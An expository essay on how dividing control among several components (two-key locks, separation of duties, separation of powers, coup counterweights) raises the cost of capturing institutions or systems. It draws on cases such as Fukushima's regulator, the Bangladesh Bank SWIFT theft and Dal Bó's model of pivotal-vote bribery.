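# Designs with several components that make it costly to capture institutions or machine systems

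## Capture and the argument for several components

Some institutions and machine systems divide control among several parts, so that nobody can control the whole by winning over one of them. A company may require two signatures on a large cheque. A constitution may require two chambers of parliament to agree before a bill becomes law, and engineers may run copies of one program on separate computers and act only on an output that most copies share. Such arrangements catch honest mistakes, and people often adopt them for that reason alone. They also defend against capture, which means gaining lasting control over what an institution or machine system does, contrary to its purpose.

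### A regulator and a payment system

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) operated on Japan's Pacific coast, melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. A ten-member commission held 900 hours of hearings on the causes. It concluded that the relationship between TEPCO and its government regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had amounted to regulatory capture, as Nuclear Engineering International reported in *A manmade accident*. On this finding, an agency meant to hold the company to safety rules had come to serve the company. Japan had a second watchdog, the Nuclear Safety Commission, but it had evidently not been enough to prevent this. In June 2012, Japan's parliament voted to create a more independent regulator. According to Eco-Business, in *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds*, the new body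 was to replace both the agency and the Nuclear Safety Commission, which had also drawn criticism.

In the machine case, an intruder gives the orders. Bangladesh's central bank keeps an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and can move money out of it with messages over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* (2018) describes a theft that prosecutors allege took place in February 2016. Intruders broke into the bank's network with deceptive emails, reached the terminals that connect to SWIFT, and stole $81 million by sending the New York Fed fraudulently authenticated orders to transfer money to accounts elsewhere in Asia. These are allegations in a criminal complaint, not court findings. The intruders' control was about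 as brief as "lasting" control can be, but they kept it until the money was gone, which was as long as they needed.

### Error, influence and outage

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that observers see capture behind almost any regulatory failure. By their definition, an industry captures regulation when its deliberate action consistently or repeatedly turns that regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore offer a model of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry's deliberate action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

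An error fails this test even if the industry profits from it, because mistakes, coincidence and bureaucratic drift can all leave a firm better off. Some famous evidence falls short of this demanding standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission in place and make use of it. Scholars have cited his letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the Commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only a prediction by an interested observer. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline business, comes closest to a proven case, though they have doubts even about that one. Similarly, the Fukushima meltdown is good evidence that regulation failed, but establishing why it failed takes other evidence.

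*Fighting Power with Power* (Bagg, 2020) uses a wider concept of state capture, which occurs whenever public power serves a partial faction or private actor at the public's expense. Such capture is often intended but doesn't have to be. The concept covers everything from apartheid to the petty corruption of a single office, and it probably includes more of what goes wrong with governments. The narrower concept, which requires intent, is more useful for designing institutions, because the argument for several components is mostly that they make control harder to gain. That doesn't stop an agency from drifting when nobody is trying to control it.

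Influence is harder to separate from capture than error is. A firm that lobbies its regulator, supplies it with data and disputes its drafts has influence, but the regulator may still rule against it. Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. In weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off with it; in strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new policy and agency. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and much of it must look like successful lobbying. A practical way to tell influence from control is to check whether the regulator still makes decisions that go against the firm on matters it cares about.

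Calling a system captured assumes that it has a known purpose and that its control has departed from that purpose. The owner of a payment system can state its purpose, but people disagree about the purpose of a public agency. Carpenter, writing at ProMarket, suggested inferring the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed. Under this approach, capture means policy that advances the industry's interests in place of the statutory goals.

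An outage differs from capture because nobody gains control of the system. The criminal complaint over the Bangladesh theft also covers WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that infected hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it significantly affected Britain's National Health Service. The attackers could stop machines but could not make the health service follow their orders.

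### Two keys

The idea of guarding against capture by dividing control has roots in both politics and computing. The political root is the case for divided government in *The Federalist No. 51*, an essay of February 1788 usually credited to James Madison. *The Federalist No. 51* proposes arranging the inside of the government so that its parts keep "each other in their proper places" (Founders Online). It describes this method as making up for "the defect of better motives" with "opposite and rival interests", and holds that the method is found in private affairs as well as public ones (National Constitution Center).

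In computing, the idea goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles. One of them, which they credit to Roger Needham, is separation of privilege. Where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is more robust and more flexible than one that opens to whoever presents a single key. Once the lock is shut, its owner can keep the keys in different places and make different people, organisations or programs responsible for them, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, and so do nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later review of the list, shows a drawer for launch codes with separate padlocks.

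In accounting, the everyday form is called separation of duties. Four jobs should each go to a different person: authorising a transaction, holding the asset, recording the transaction, and reconciling the records with what is there. A clerk who both approves invoices and keeps the books can pay a supplier who does not exist and then hide the payment. If someone else keeps the books, the clerk needs that person to help or to be careless. Separating the jobs costs money because the same work takes more people, and small firms often lack the staff.

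### Components and thresholds

A component is a body, person, key or machine whose consent or output helps determine what the system does. A threshold is the rule that k of the system's n components must agree before it acts, which engineers write as "k of n". A cheque that two people must both sign has a threshold of two of two, and a panel of three judges that decides by majority has a threshold of two of three.

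An attacker who controls some of the components may be able to seize the system, making it do what the attacker wants, or block it, which only stops it from acting. If payments need two signatures, a dishonest treasurer who is one of the two signatories cannot pay herself, but she can hold up payments to suppliers by refusing to sign. Raising the number of components that must agree makes seizing harder and blocking easier.

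How much blocking matters depends on what happens when the system does nothing. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to make refusal the default, so that a mechanism that fails denies access. This suits a vault, but it suits a safety regulator badly if the plant keeps running until the regulator acts, because a company that wants to be left alone then has no need to capture the regulator. Olney made much the same point about the railroads, observing that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision although that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Lawmakers can reverse the default by requiring a licence that expires unless several bodies renew it. The company then needs a decision in its favour, so dividing control among those bodies protects the public again.

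### The argument in five premises

The claim that several components make capture costly rests on five premises:

1. No single component suffices to make the system act.
2. Each component is costly to compromise, and the costs add up.
3. Compromising one component does not help to compromise another.
4. The components do not join forces against the purpose of the system.
5. The attacker must hold enough of the components at the same time, and cannot change the rules instead.

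If all five conditions hold, an attacker who wants to seize a system with a threshold of k must spend at least the combined cost of the k cheapest compromises. The design works if that total is more than the attacker can spend or more than control is worth to them.

Whether the first premise holds tends to depend on the exceptions to the rules, so reading the rules alone may not settle it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a system to check the authority behind every access, including access during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A payment system that requires two keys for ordinary transfers but lets one administrator in with one password for repairs has a real threshold of one.

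The same paper advises designers to compare the effort of getting round a mechanism, its "work factor", with the resources of the likely attacker. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which may be enough against somebody typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them in less than half a second. The paper also warns that nobody can calculate the work factor for many mechanisms, because attackers get in by waiting for a hardware fault or searching for a programming error, and nobody knows how long either will take. This bears on the second premise, because the effort needed to win over an official is surely no easier to estimate. The claim that "the costs add up" is therefore usually a judgement made without figures.

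The Bangladesh theft shows how the third premise can fail. Before money moved, the central bank had to send an order and the New York Fed had to carry it out. The prosecutors describe no break-in at the Fed. The intruders held the terminals that authenticated the orders, and for the $81 million that left the account, that was enough to make the second component, the Fed, carry them out. Another of the 1975 principles addresses this danger. Designers should minimise the mechanisms that several users share and depend on, because each is a possible path from one user to another. When several components fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

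Components can also defeat the design by colluding, without an outsider compromising each one. A cashier and a bookkeeper who split stolen money undo the separation of their duties. Bangladesh claimed in a lawsuit that Rizal Commercial Banking Corp. of the Philippines, which received the country's money, and eight of the bank's officers had conspired with the hackers and others, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*. If the claim is true, a bank that could have refused suspicious transfers was helping to bring them in.

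The fifth premise concerns two kinds of attack. An attacker might capture components one at a time, years apart, and keep each one, so that it never needs the resources to capture them all at once. It might instead rewrite the threshold, which removes the need to capture them. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the second problem with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can reach a file, one must check whether he is on the list of permitted users, whether he can change that list, whether he can change who may change it, and so on. Constitutions have the same regress in their amendment procedures and powers of appointment.

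### What independence buys

A small calculation shows how much protection the premises promise. Suppose that an attacker has a probability of 0.1 of compromising any given component. A system with one component then falls with probability 0.1. Now take a system with three components, and suppose that success against one leaves the attacker's chances against the others unchanged. The attacker compromises all three with probability

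0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

There are three ways to compromise exactly two, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The probability of compromising at least two is therefore

3 × 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.028.

If each of three components independently has a 0.1 probability of being captured, a system that needs all three to agree before it acts is a hundred times less likely to be seized than a single component. If two of the three suffice, it is between three and four times less likely. Requiring all three to agree also lets any one compromised component block action, and the probability that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271.

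Both 0.001 and 0.028 depend on the third premise. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the second component still falls with probability 0.1 after the first has fallen, and the third still falls with probability 0.1 after the first two have. If one flaw opens all three together, both figures rise to 0.1, and the extra components give no added protection against seizure.

The starting figure of 0.1 also matters. It is fixed, as it would be for an accident, but a determined attacker can raise the probability of compromise by spending more. If that probability reaches 0.5 for each component, a system that acts on any two of three is compromised with probability 0.5, the same as a single component. Above 0.5, the system is more likely to be compromised than a single component, even when the components are independent.

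## Separation of powers among incompatible bodies

A second committee adds little protection if an attacker can win it over in the same way as the first. If the members of both come from one profession, answer to one minister and hope for the same jobs afterwards, whatever persuades one committee will probably persuade the other. Constitutions try to avoid this with incompatible bodies, which differ in selection, term, interest or method. These differences are meant to make the third premise true, so that compromising one component doesn't help an attacker compromise the next. If the bodies are also rivals, the fourth premise becomes more plausible too, because rivals have less reason to join forces.

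### Ways of making bodies differ

The United States Constitution uses most of the known methods at once, which makes it a convenient example.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Term | What it can do to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives | Voters in districts | Two years | Refuse a bill; impeach officials |
| Senate | State legislatures until 1913, state voters since | Six years, with a third of the seats up every two years | Refuse a bill, a treaty or an appointment; try impeachments |
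| President | Electors from each state | Four years | Veto a bill; nominate judges |
| Federal courts | The president nominates, the Senate confirms | During good behaviour, in practice for life | Refuse to apply a law that conflicts with the Constitution |

The two chambers of Congress answer to different electorates. House seats are apportioned by population, but every state has two senators, so California and Wyoming have equal weight in the Senate even though California had nearly seventy times as many residents in the 2020 census. A movement that is strong in a few populous states can win the House but fall well short in the Senate, and one that is strong in many small states can do the reverse.

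Different terms of office stop a faction from taking control of every branch in one election. Suppose that a faction with no seats won every federal contest on a single day. It would hold the House, a third of the Senate, the presidency if that was on the ballot, and none of the courts. It would have to win again two years later to control the Senate, and even then it would have to wait for judges to die, retire or face impeachment. Different terms only slow down a patient faction that keeps winning elections.

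Different methods of selection make capture harder because they call for different resources. A House candidate has to persuade many voters in one district, while a lawyer who wants to be a federal judge has to persuade a president and a majority of senators. A group that is good at the first may be poor at the second. The bodies also hold different powers, so an attacker who captures one gets only part of what they want. A faction that controls Congress can pass a law but can't prosecute anyone under it.

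Opposed interests are harder to write into a constitution. They tend to come from the work each body does. A finance ministry that has to raise the money has a reason to resist a defence ministry that wants to spend it, whoever runs them.

None of these differences would help much if the same people could sit in two bodies at once. The incompatibility clause in Article I, section 6, of the US Constitution bars anyone who holds an office under the United States from being a member of either chamber of Congress at the same time. Another rule in that section bars members of Congress, during the term for which they were elected, from taking any civil office that Congress created, or whose pay it raised, in that term. The drafters knew that British ministers had kept their majorities in the House of Commons partly by giving paid posts to its members. Britain still expects its ministers to sit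 in Parliament, but it limits the danger by allowing no more than 95 of them to sit and vote in the Commons.

The American clause forbids holding two offices at once, but a senator can still do a president favours for years in the hope of a cabinet post, then resign to take it. The companion rule proved easy to weaken. When Richard Nixon wanted Senator William Saxbe as his attorney general in 1973, the rule stood in the way because the attorney general's salary had risen during Saxbe's Senate term. Congress cut the salary back to its earlier level, and the appointment went ahead.

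### Motives in place of written boundaries

James Madison thought that a constitution would not restrain the bodies of government merely by listing what each may do and forbidding the rest. In *The Federalist No. 48* he called such lists "parchment barriers" and pointed to Virginia and Pennsylvania, whose constitutions separated the powers of government but whose legislatures kept taking over the work of the other departments. When someone crosses a written boundary, someone else has to notice, object, and have the power to enforce the objection.

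*The Federalist No. 51* is about where those objectors will come from. Early in the essay, Madison argued that if the executive or the judges depended on the legislature for their pay, their independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal". The Constitution applies this principle by barring Congress from changing a president's pay during the term and from lowering a judge's pay.

Madison placed more weight on a second safeguard, which was to give the people who run each department both the constitutional means and the "personal motives" to resist the others. A veto is one such means. The motive comes from tying an official's own interest to the rights of the office, so that a senator who lets the president ignore the Senate's power over appointments loses personal importance. Madison summarized the idea as "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." On this account, senators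 don't need to care about the Constitution at all, provided that their vanity is tied to the Senate.

Madison also wanted each defence to match the danger. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch of a republic, so he favoured splitting it into two chambers elected in different ways, and he thought the weaker executive might need strengthening. Other branches appoint judges, but he argued that permanent tenure would soon end the judges' sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them.

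Separation of powers assumes that ambitious officials will want to defend their own institution. A senator whose career depends on the Senate's standing will defend the Senate, but one whose career depends on the president's goodwill will serve the president out of the same ambition.

### Two bodies and one budget

Two centuries later, *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini 1996, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1997) put an argument of this kind into a formal model. The paper treats a constitution as an incomplete contract. Its drafters cannot foresee every situation, so officials always have some room to abuse their power. Elections are the main discipline on officials but are not sufficient. The paper's main result is that separating the executive from the legislature also helps, but only if checks and balances both set the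 two bodies' interests against each other and require them to agree on policy.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why both are needed. Suppose a government can raise up to 100 in taxes each year, and the public services that voters want cost 40. Officials can take money for themselves. Voters cannot stop them during the year, but can vote them out afterwards. Officials value a payment next year at nine-tenths of the same payment this year.

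Start with a single official who controls everything. He can take all 100 this year and lose office, or take a smaller amount r every year and stay. The second course is worth

r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = 10r.

He will stay within limits only if 10r is at least 100, so voters have to tolerate him taking 10 a year. If they insist on less, he does better by looting the treasury at once, so elections discipline officials only partly.

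Now divide the government into two bodies, and let each draw on the treasury without the other's consent. Each can take r a year and stay in office, or grab everything except the other's share and leave. To keep each of them honest, voters need

10r = 100 − r,

which gives r of about 9.1. There are two bodies to satisfy, so the total rises to about 18.2, nearly twice what the single official took. Division alone has made the abuse worse. The companion paper, Persson, Roland and Tabellini's *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), identifies this danger as a "common pool" problem, the same trouble that fishermen have with a shared lake: each takes from a stock that all of them pay for. In the vocabulary of thresholds, two bodies that can each act alone form a system with a threshold of one of two, which gives a thief two doors to choose from.

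A joint-consent rule, under which neither body can spend anything unless the other agrees, removes the common pool. But if the two bodies want the same thing, they can agree to take 100, split it and leave office together. To prevent that, voters must allow them a combined 10 a year, the same amount they had to allow the single official, so adding the second body leaves voters no better or worse off.

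The gain comes from adding a conflict of interest. One way to create it is to split the budget into two decisions. The executive proposes its size, and the legislature decides who gets what within it, including anything the politicians keep. A larger budget is then no use to the executive, because the legislature would pocket the difference. An executive that places any value at all on staying in office will propose only what the voters will accept: 40 for services plus whatever the legislature must have to behave. The most the legislature can steal in one year is now that smaller budget, so the condition becomes

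10r = 40 + r,

and r falls to about 4.4. The total is less than half of what a single official would take. Persson and colleagues describe the general strategy as playing one body against the other and aligning the interest of the weaker one with that of the voters. In the example, the executive is weaker in the sense that it has no say over the spoils, and that is why voters can rely on it to keep the budget small.

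The model is also meant to show that this conflict can help voters learn what services cost. If the legislature falsely announced that services cost 60 so that it could keep 20, an executive that gets none of the 20 would have no reason to back the story.

Collusion undoes all of this. Suppose that the legislature privately offers the executive 30 out of a budget of 100. The legislature would keep 70, which is more than the value it places on its stream of honest income (about 44), and the executive would get 30 instead of nothing. Both would come out ahead despite losing office, and voters would lose a year of public services. To remove the temptation, voters would again have to let the two bodies take 10 a year between them, as if they were a single body. Bribery models address how large such a payment must be when several people can each refuse it.

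Persson and colleagues found the benefits of separating powers in parliamentary systems as well as presidential ones, but warned that parliamentary rules for appointing governments must be designed to prevent collusion. That is a natural worry where the legislature's majority puts the executive in office. *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) uses a further model to compare the two systems and concludes that presidential ones separate powers more clearly because nothing in them rewards legislators for sticking together. The parliamentary system in that model had more waste but came closer to supplying enough public goods, so a clean separation has a drawback even in theory.

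The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. In the example, voters always see what each body has taken and punish it accordingly, whereas real voters often judge a politician by party first.

### One party in several branches

Madison wrote before the United States had organised national parties. "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes (*Harvard Law Review*, June 2006), argues against the orthodox account of the separation of powers (NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*). In a lecture the next year, Pildes said that competition between parties drives government, rather than competition between the executive, legislative and judicial branches (NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*). When different parties hold the presidency and Congress, each has a reason to expose the other, but when one party holds both,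 a member of that party in Congress who embarrasses the president also damages the party his own re-election depends on.

A political party is a shared route into several components. Although the elections are separate, a voter who chooses by party label makes much the same choice in each. The presidencies that began in 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025 all started with one party holding the White House and both chambers of Congress, though in 2021 control of the Senate depended on the vice-president's casting vote.

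Justice Robert Jackson had already noticed the effect in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. He wrote that party loyalties extend a president's effective control into other branches of government. The best evidence for this comes from comparing periods of unified and divided government. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the other party held the presidency. If members had been defending the powers of Congress as an institution, they would have given presidents of their own party just as little discretion.

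David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991), however, found that from 1946 to 1990 Congress passed about as many important laws, and held about as many major investigations of the executive, whether or not one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Party control evidently did not decide everything in those decades. But the parties were far less unified then, with conservative Southern Democrats often voting with Republicans, so the finding may apply poorly to Congress now.

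Wald (2007), a retired chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington writing with a law professor, argued instead that Congress had let its way of working decay for decades, until it lacked the cohesion to resist an overbearing executive even when it wanted to. If Congress lacks the capacity to resist, a change of party control should make little difference to its behaviour, whereas if it lacks the will, it should start resisting as soon as the other party takes a chamber. The pattern in delegation fits the second prediction better, though a weak Congress might lack both capacity and will.

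The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) argues that the source of opposition matters. On its account, the Madisonian scheme leads us to expect members to protect the power of Congress as members of Congress, and it has broken down when they discover constitutional limits only under a president of the other party. This matters for design because a check that depends on institutional loyalty is always there, while one that depends on party rivalry comes and goes with elections and disappears when one faction is winning everywhere, which is when people need it most.

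Federalism is one check that remains even when one party controls both the presidency and Congress. Madison counted the division of power between the national government and the states as part of a "double security", and governors and state attorneys general from the party out of power in Washington regularly sue the federal government. The legal scholar Jessica Bulman-Pozen argued in "Partisan Federalism" (2014) that party competition gives states their reason to resist. On this view, parties strengthen the states' check on the national government even as they weaken the checks between its branches.

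Life tenure, which Madison defended, also makes the federal courts harder to capture. Judges outlast the presidents who appoint them, so the bench at any time reflects several past elections. In 1974 the Supreme Court voted 8–0 to order Nixon to hand over the White House tapes, and three of the eight justices were his own appointees. The ruling is strong evidence for life tenure, but it is only one case, and Nixon was already losing support within his party by then. The protection also weakens as one party keeps filling vacancies, and a government that can change the size of a court can add judges without waiting for vacancies.

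Parties also divide internally. The Senate that rejected Franklin Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Supreme Court in 1937 had an overwhelming majority from his own party. In July 2017, the Republican majority in the Senate was so narrow that three Republicans voting with the Democrats were enough to defeat their party's attempt to repeal much of the health-care law known as Obamacare. The objection does show that the number of branches is not a reliable count of independent checks, which changes with elections and party discipline.

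Designers can respond by giving powers directly to the opposition. Germany's constitution obliges its parliament, the Bundestag, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one, so the governing majority cannot block an investigation by voting against it. The voting system matters too. In an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, the legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum extended the argument about parties to every form of government and pointed out that the voting system shapes the party system. Where seats closely match vote shares, one party seldom wins a majority, and coalition partners can then check each other within a single branch.

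### Counterweights to an army

An army officer with a few hundred loyal troops near the palace may be able to seize power by force. Rulers who fear a coup therefore often build a second armed force outside the regular army's command, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police or a militia. This practice is called counterbalancing. In an interview in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin says that such a force is a counterweight if it reports to the ruler or a civilian ministry independently of the military chain of command and has access to the places that plotters would have to take.

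This is separation of powers among armed forces. It differs ethically from the usual kind because a counterweight protects whoever is in power, who may already have captured the state. The evidence is useful here for showing how the mechanism works, because coups are frequent enough to count and everyone can see whether they succeed.

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how three Middle Eastern regimes protected themselves against coups. There were 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power there in November 1970, and Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979. Both were still ruling when Quinlivan wrote, despite military defeats.

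He found five elements in Syria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. The regimes put people with family, ethnic or religious ties to the ruler in the positions that matter in a coup. They built a parallel military. They ran several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another and reported to the leadership through separate channels. They encouraged professional expertise in the regular army, and they spent enough money to sustain the arrangement.

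In Quinlivan's account, the parallel force has to be large, loyal and close enough to fight disloyal units near the centres of power, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. It also needs real military equipment so that army officers will take it into account. A large but lightly armed force is a poor substitute. Iraq's Popular Army, a party militia, may have reached 650,000 people during the war with Iran, but it often collapsed when the Iranians attacked. The Republican Guard started that war with little more than a single brigade. When Iraq sent that brigade to fight for the city of Khorramshahr in October 1980, a unit went back to Baghdad to carry out the Guard's original task of protecting the regime.

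Recruitment and geography made Saudi Arabia's regular army and National Guard incompatible. The army recruited heavily from the Hejaz, the western region that the founding king, Ibn Saud, had conquered. The Guard recruited from tribes, mostly in the central region of Nejd, that had supported him during a revolt in 1929. In the 1970s the kingdom stationed the army in purpose-built military cities near its borders and placed the main Guard garrisons between the army and the capital. To reach the capital, a plotter in the army would have had to win over Guardsmen who had different loyalties and served under a separate command.

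A force built on special loyalties is limited by the size of the loyal group. The Alawites, the religious minority to which Asad belonged, made up 12 per cent of Syria's population, and men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 per cent of Syrians. If every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, there would have been about 13.7 of them for every 1,000 Syrians, while Quinlivan estimated that a serious internal conflict could require up to 20. A small trusted group can guard a palace, and perhaps police a country, but it cannot also fill a large army. The regime has to recruit its regular soldiers from communities it trusts less, which is why it wants the counterweight.

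These cases have a weakness as evidence, because Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived. Many others may have done the same things and fallen. De Bruin criticized earlier work on counterbalancing for this and set out to include failures. She published her first results in a 2018 article and her book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, in 2020. De Bruin (2021) explained in *6+1 Questions* that she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record who supervised, staffed, equipped and deployed each security force in 110 countries over fifty years. That detail let her distinguish forces that could oppose the army from those that only had a grand name.

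Her data show that coups against rulers with counterweights are less likely to succeed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* adds that nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, and that military strength correlated only weakly with both coup success and counterbalancing. Differences in military strength alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Counterweights might work for either of two reasons. Plotters may find it hard to coordinate, because commanders of separate forces seldom meet and would attract suspicion if they did. Alternatively, the commanders of the second force may resist because they cannot trust the plotters, since a new regime could disband a guard that had been loyal to the old one. De Bruin traced sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which had failed, and found that the second explanation, which includes the threat of armed resistance, accounted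 for far more of what happened. Her cases included attempts against Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, Hassan II in Morocco and Manuel Noriega in Panama. As in Madison's argument about motives, the guard opposes the coup because its own position is at stake, and it would do so even if it could talk to the plotters freely.

Austin Matthews studied a narrower mechanism, the capture of the leader, in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Plotters were significantly more likely to succeed if they captured the leader, and substantially less likely to capture him if a presidential guard independent of the army was near him.

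De Bruin found that having counterweights did not deter coup attempts, and that creating a new one raised the risk of an attempt in the following year. Officers resent losing money and status to a rival force, and some may prefer to act before it is ready. The risk seems to depend on the type of force. New militias and new intelligence services were associated with a higher risk, but she found no statistically significant relationship for new presidential guards or militarised police.

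Her four longer case studies only partly fit that pattern. In Sierra Leone (1968–74) and Cuba (1959–65), Siaka Stevens and Fidel Castro created paramilitary police and stayed in power. In Mali (1960–68), Modibo Keita built up a popular militia and lost power in a coup. But in Ghana (1960–66), the army also overthrew Kwame Nkrumah, whose counterweight was a presidential guard, the type that looks fairly safe in the wider data.

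The two effects pull against each other, because the risk of losing power is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Suppose that a counterweight reduced the chance of success from one half to one third. A rise of one half in the number of attempts would cancel the whole gain:

½ × 1 = ⅓ × 1.5.

De Bruin concluded that armed counterweights may leave regimes less secure overall. She also found that a coup attempt is more likely to grow into a civil war when a counterweight exists. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and one in 1965 that turned into a civil war. When two armies block each other, the result can be a battle in the capital instead of the delay that blocking causes in a legislature.

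Other researchers disagree about whether counterbalancing deters coups. Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which covered the whole world from 1961 to 2000, found it effective. Powell (2017) cited several studies to support the view that coup-proofing makes coups less likely, but added that a ruler who fears a coup may be reluctant to send his most trusted forces away from the capital to deal with a rebellion. Jerg Gutmann, an economist at the University of Hamburg, wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He co-wrote *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, which tested 66 proposed causes of coups in 164 countries between 1952 and 2011, using more than three million variants of the statistical model. Gutmann also wanted to see the old and new measures of counterbalancing compared directly. He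 seems right to want this, since some of the disagreement may come from counting different forces as counterweights.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in all of these studies. A ruler who suspects a plot may create a guard in response, and the coup attempt that follows then looks like a result of the guard. De Bruin acknowledged that her data could not rule this out. In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, November 2025), Kyzym studied whether failed coups lead rulers to add counterweights. He compared changes in autocracies that had experienced a failed coup with changes in those that had not, and found that dictators add counterweights after surviving one. The effect was statistically significant but moderate. His explanation is that a failed coup gives the ruler a chance to divide the armed forces with less risk of retaliation. If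 he is right, some rulers with counterweights had already shown that they could defeat a coup before adding them, and part of their later success may have little to do with the new force.

Recent coups in West Africa show that a force meant as a counterweight to the army can itself seize power. Niger's presidential guard, one of the country's most professional and best-equipped units, led the 2023 coup. In *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap*, Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes (2026) group it with coups by special-forces officers in Guinea and by officers from combat-hardened or counterterrorism units in Mali and Burkina Faso. They argue that elite units gather resources, prestige and cohesion until their officers believe they can act without civilian authority. They selected countries that had had coups, so their cases cannot show how often such units stay loyal. The risk is still built into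 the design, because a guard that is strong enough to stop the army and close enough to the president to protect him is also in the best position to arrest him.

On 7 December 2025, members of Benin's special forces seized the national television station, tried to detain President Patrice Talon and took senior officers hostage. The attempt collapsed within hours. Loyal troops restored civilian control with the help of Nigerian airstrikes and an intervention by ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. Some of the forces that opposed the attempt were therefore foreign, and their commanders did not owe their posts to anyone in Benin.

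## When the costs of capture add up and when they do not

The second premise of the argument for several components is that each one is costly to compromise and that the costs add up. An attacker who needs three officials should then pay about three times as much as one who needs only one. This can be badly wrong for committees that vote. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that an outsider can get a committee to approve a proposal that every member opposes, and pay almost nothing for it.

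### Paying only for the deciding vote

The trick is to make each bribe depend on whether the vote was pivotal, meaning that it alone decided the outcome. In Dal Bó's story, three neighbours own a green together and vote on a developer's offer to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses. Two votes are enough to accept. Suppose that each neighbour loses 10 if the sale goes through. The developer promises each of them 11 for a yes vote that turns out to be pivotal and 0.01 for any other yes vote. Each neighbour then faces this choice:

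| How the other two vote | Result of voting yes | Result of voting no |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0.01 | 0 |
| One yes, one no | 11 − 10 = 1 | 0 |
| Both yes | 0.01 − 10 = −9.99 | −10 |

Voting yes pays better in every row, so all three vote yes. No single neighbour could then have stopped the sale, so nobody earns the 11. The developer owes 0.03 in total, while the neighbours have lost 30 between them. If one person had owned the green and stood to lose 10, the developer would have had to pay more than 10, so the committee is far cheaper to capture than an individual.

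The neighbours would all be better off if they all voted no, but each does better by voting yes whatever the others do. Promising one another beforehand to vote no doesn't help, because each still gains by breaking the promise. They would need an agreement that someone could enforce.

If the rule instead requires all three to consent, each yes vote is pivotal, and the developer owes 11 for each, or 33 in total. She could have offered slightly less, but never less than 30 in total, because any neighbour can stop the sale and so she must cover every neighbour's loss. The costs therefore add up in full under unanimity but hardly at all under a weaker rule. This holds for a committee of any size, provided that under the weaker rule the briber makes offers to at least one more member than the rule requires. However, unanimity also lets one bribed or stubborn member block everything.

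Dal Bó offers the model as one explanation for the old puzzle of why interest groups seem to win favours worth far more than they spend on influence. He cites American data from Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder in which the benefits to certain groups averaged around 10,000 times their spending. Those three scholars concluded instead that people mostly give to campaigns to take part in politics and buy little with the money, and the ratio fits that explanation too.

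### What the briber must be able to do

The offer works only if the members believe the briber would pay. She ends up paying 0.03, but she would owe 22 if exactly two neighbours voted yes, and no court would enforce the bribe. Dal Bó has in mind a briber such as a large company that deals with one legislature after another and wants a reputation for keeping its word. A longer version of the paper, *Bribing Voters* (2000), adds that the briber might save money if members overestimate her wealth or her stake in the result.

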